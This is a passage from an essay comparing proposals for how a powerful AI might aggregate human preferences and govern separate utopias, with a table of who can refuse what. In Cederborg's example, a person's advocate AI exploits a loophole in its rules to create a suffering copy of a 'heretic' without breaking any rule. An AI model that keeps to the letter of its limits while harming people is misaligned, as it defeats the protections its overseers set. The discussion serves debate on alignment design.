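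A person in this system could refuse almost everything that other people might impose on her. She could even use what Roko calls a "cosmic block" to stop others from knowing that she exists, except through agreed tests, such as a check for torture. But she couldn't refuse the baseline rules or do without the system that runs her utopia, so even if she cut herself off from everyone else, she would still be under the jurisdiction of whoever enforces the rules.

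Cederborg argues in comments on the proposal that rules limiting what each person's advocate may do wouldn't protect people, even with perfect enforcement. In his example, Bob doesn't want to hurt anybody, but he believes that an ethical AI must punish heretics, and Steve is a heretic. Bob's advocate may create new minds only if they enthusiastically consent to existing, and it may not torture them. So it creates OldSteve, a version of Steve who thinks he has a duty to exist and who suffers terribly from his own inner conflicts. This breaks no rule, and Steve, who would be horrified, never finds out.

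Roko answers that the advocate couldn't design OldSteve if a cosmic block kept it from knowing about Steve. Roko also points out that people who live far from others rarely need much policing, because most conflicts come from proximity. That is a fair point about human criminals, but it's less reassuring about an advocate that can build a copy of its victim without having to travel. Cederborg thinks that humans could never close every loophole against an AI smarter than they are, and that it would be better not to create AIs that want to hurt Steve. Roko objects that giving everyone influence over the preferences of a single AI would cause far more conflict than giving people separate places.

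They also disagree about a way to limit what others do in their utopias. Roko suggests letting anyone stop a computation by giving up as many resources as it uses, with both sides' resources then destroyed. This is meant to give people who hate something in another utopia a response that takes fewer resources than attacking the whole system. Cederborg replies that ten people with modest needs could use this to kill nine people they disliked and live on what was left. If the valley's 1,000 adults had equal shares, the 620 could kill the 380 and still have 240 shares. The threat alone might be enough, since the 380 would probably rather obey.

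Roko also expects that most people would want a utopia full of other people, with themselves at the top. Some of the inhabitants would be new minds, created for someone else's benefit. Roko would protect them by requiring informed consent, and perhaps by checking how much of their lives they spend in misery. But if a woman who consented at the start can't leave later, she is in the same position as the woman whose seceded valley bars her from owning property, except that one man rules her instead of a council.

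### Who can refuse what

The proposals differ in who can refuse and in what they can refuse.

| Proposal | Unit | What the unit can refuse | Who enforces the refusal | What happens to dissenters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yudkowsky's original version | Humanity as a whole | The AI's rule, by having it replace itself or shut down | The AI | They live under the collective result |
| The parliamentary version | Each person's simulated delegate | Nothing outright, though delegates can trade votes | The AI that runs the parliament | They live under the bargain, which may harm them |
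| Cederborg's rule | Each person | Other people's preferences about her, unless they show concern for her well-being | The AI, when it adopts preferences | They stay under the AI's rule |
| Rost's case | Human institutions | The AI's mandate and its renewal | The same institutions, if they are able to | Their institutions' decision binds them |
| Roko's utopias | Each person | Other people's company and most of their influence | The common system | They get utopias of their own, under the baseline rules |

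None of these lets the valley, or anyone in it, leave the AI's jurisdiction. Alexander's archipelago comes closer, but its central government still has authority over every colony.

If a right to leave were added to Cederborg's rule, a resident who left should keep her veto. The rule protects only the people whose preferences the AI combines. If the AI removed her from that group when she left, it could adopt other people's hostile preferences about her without her approval, and it could still affect her outside its jurisdiction.
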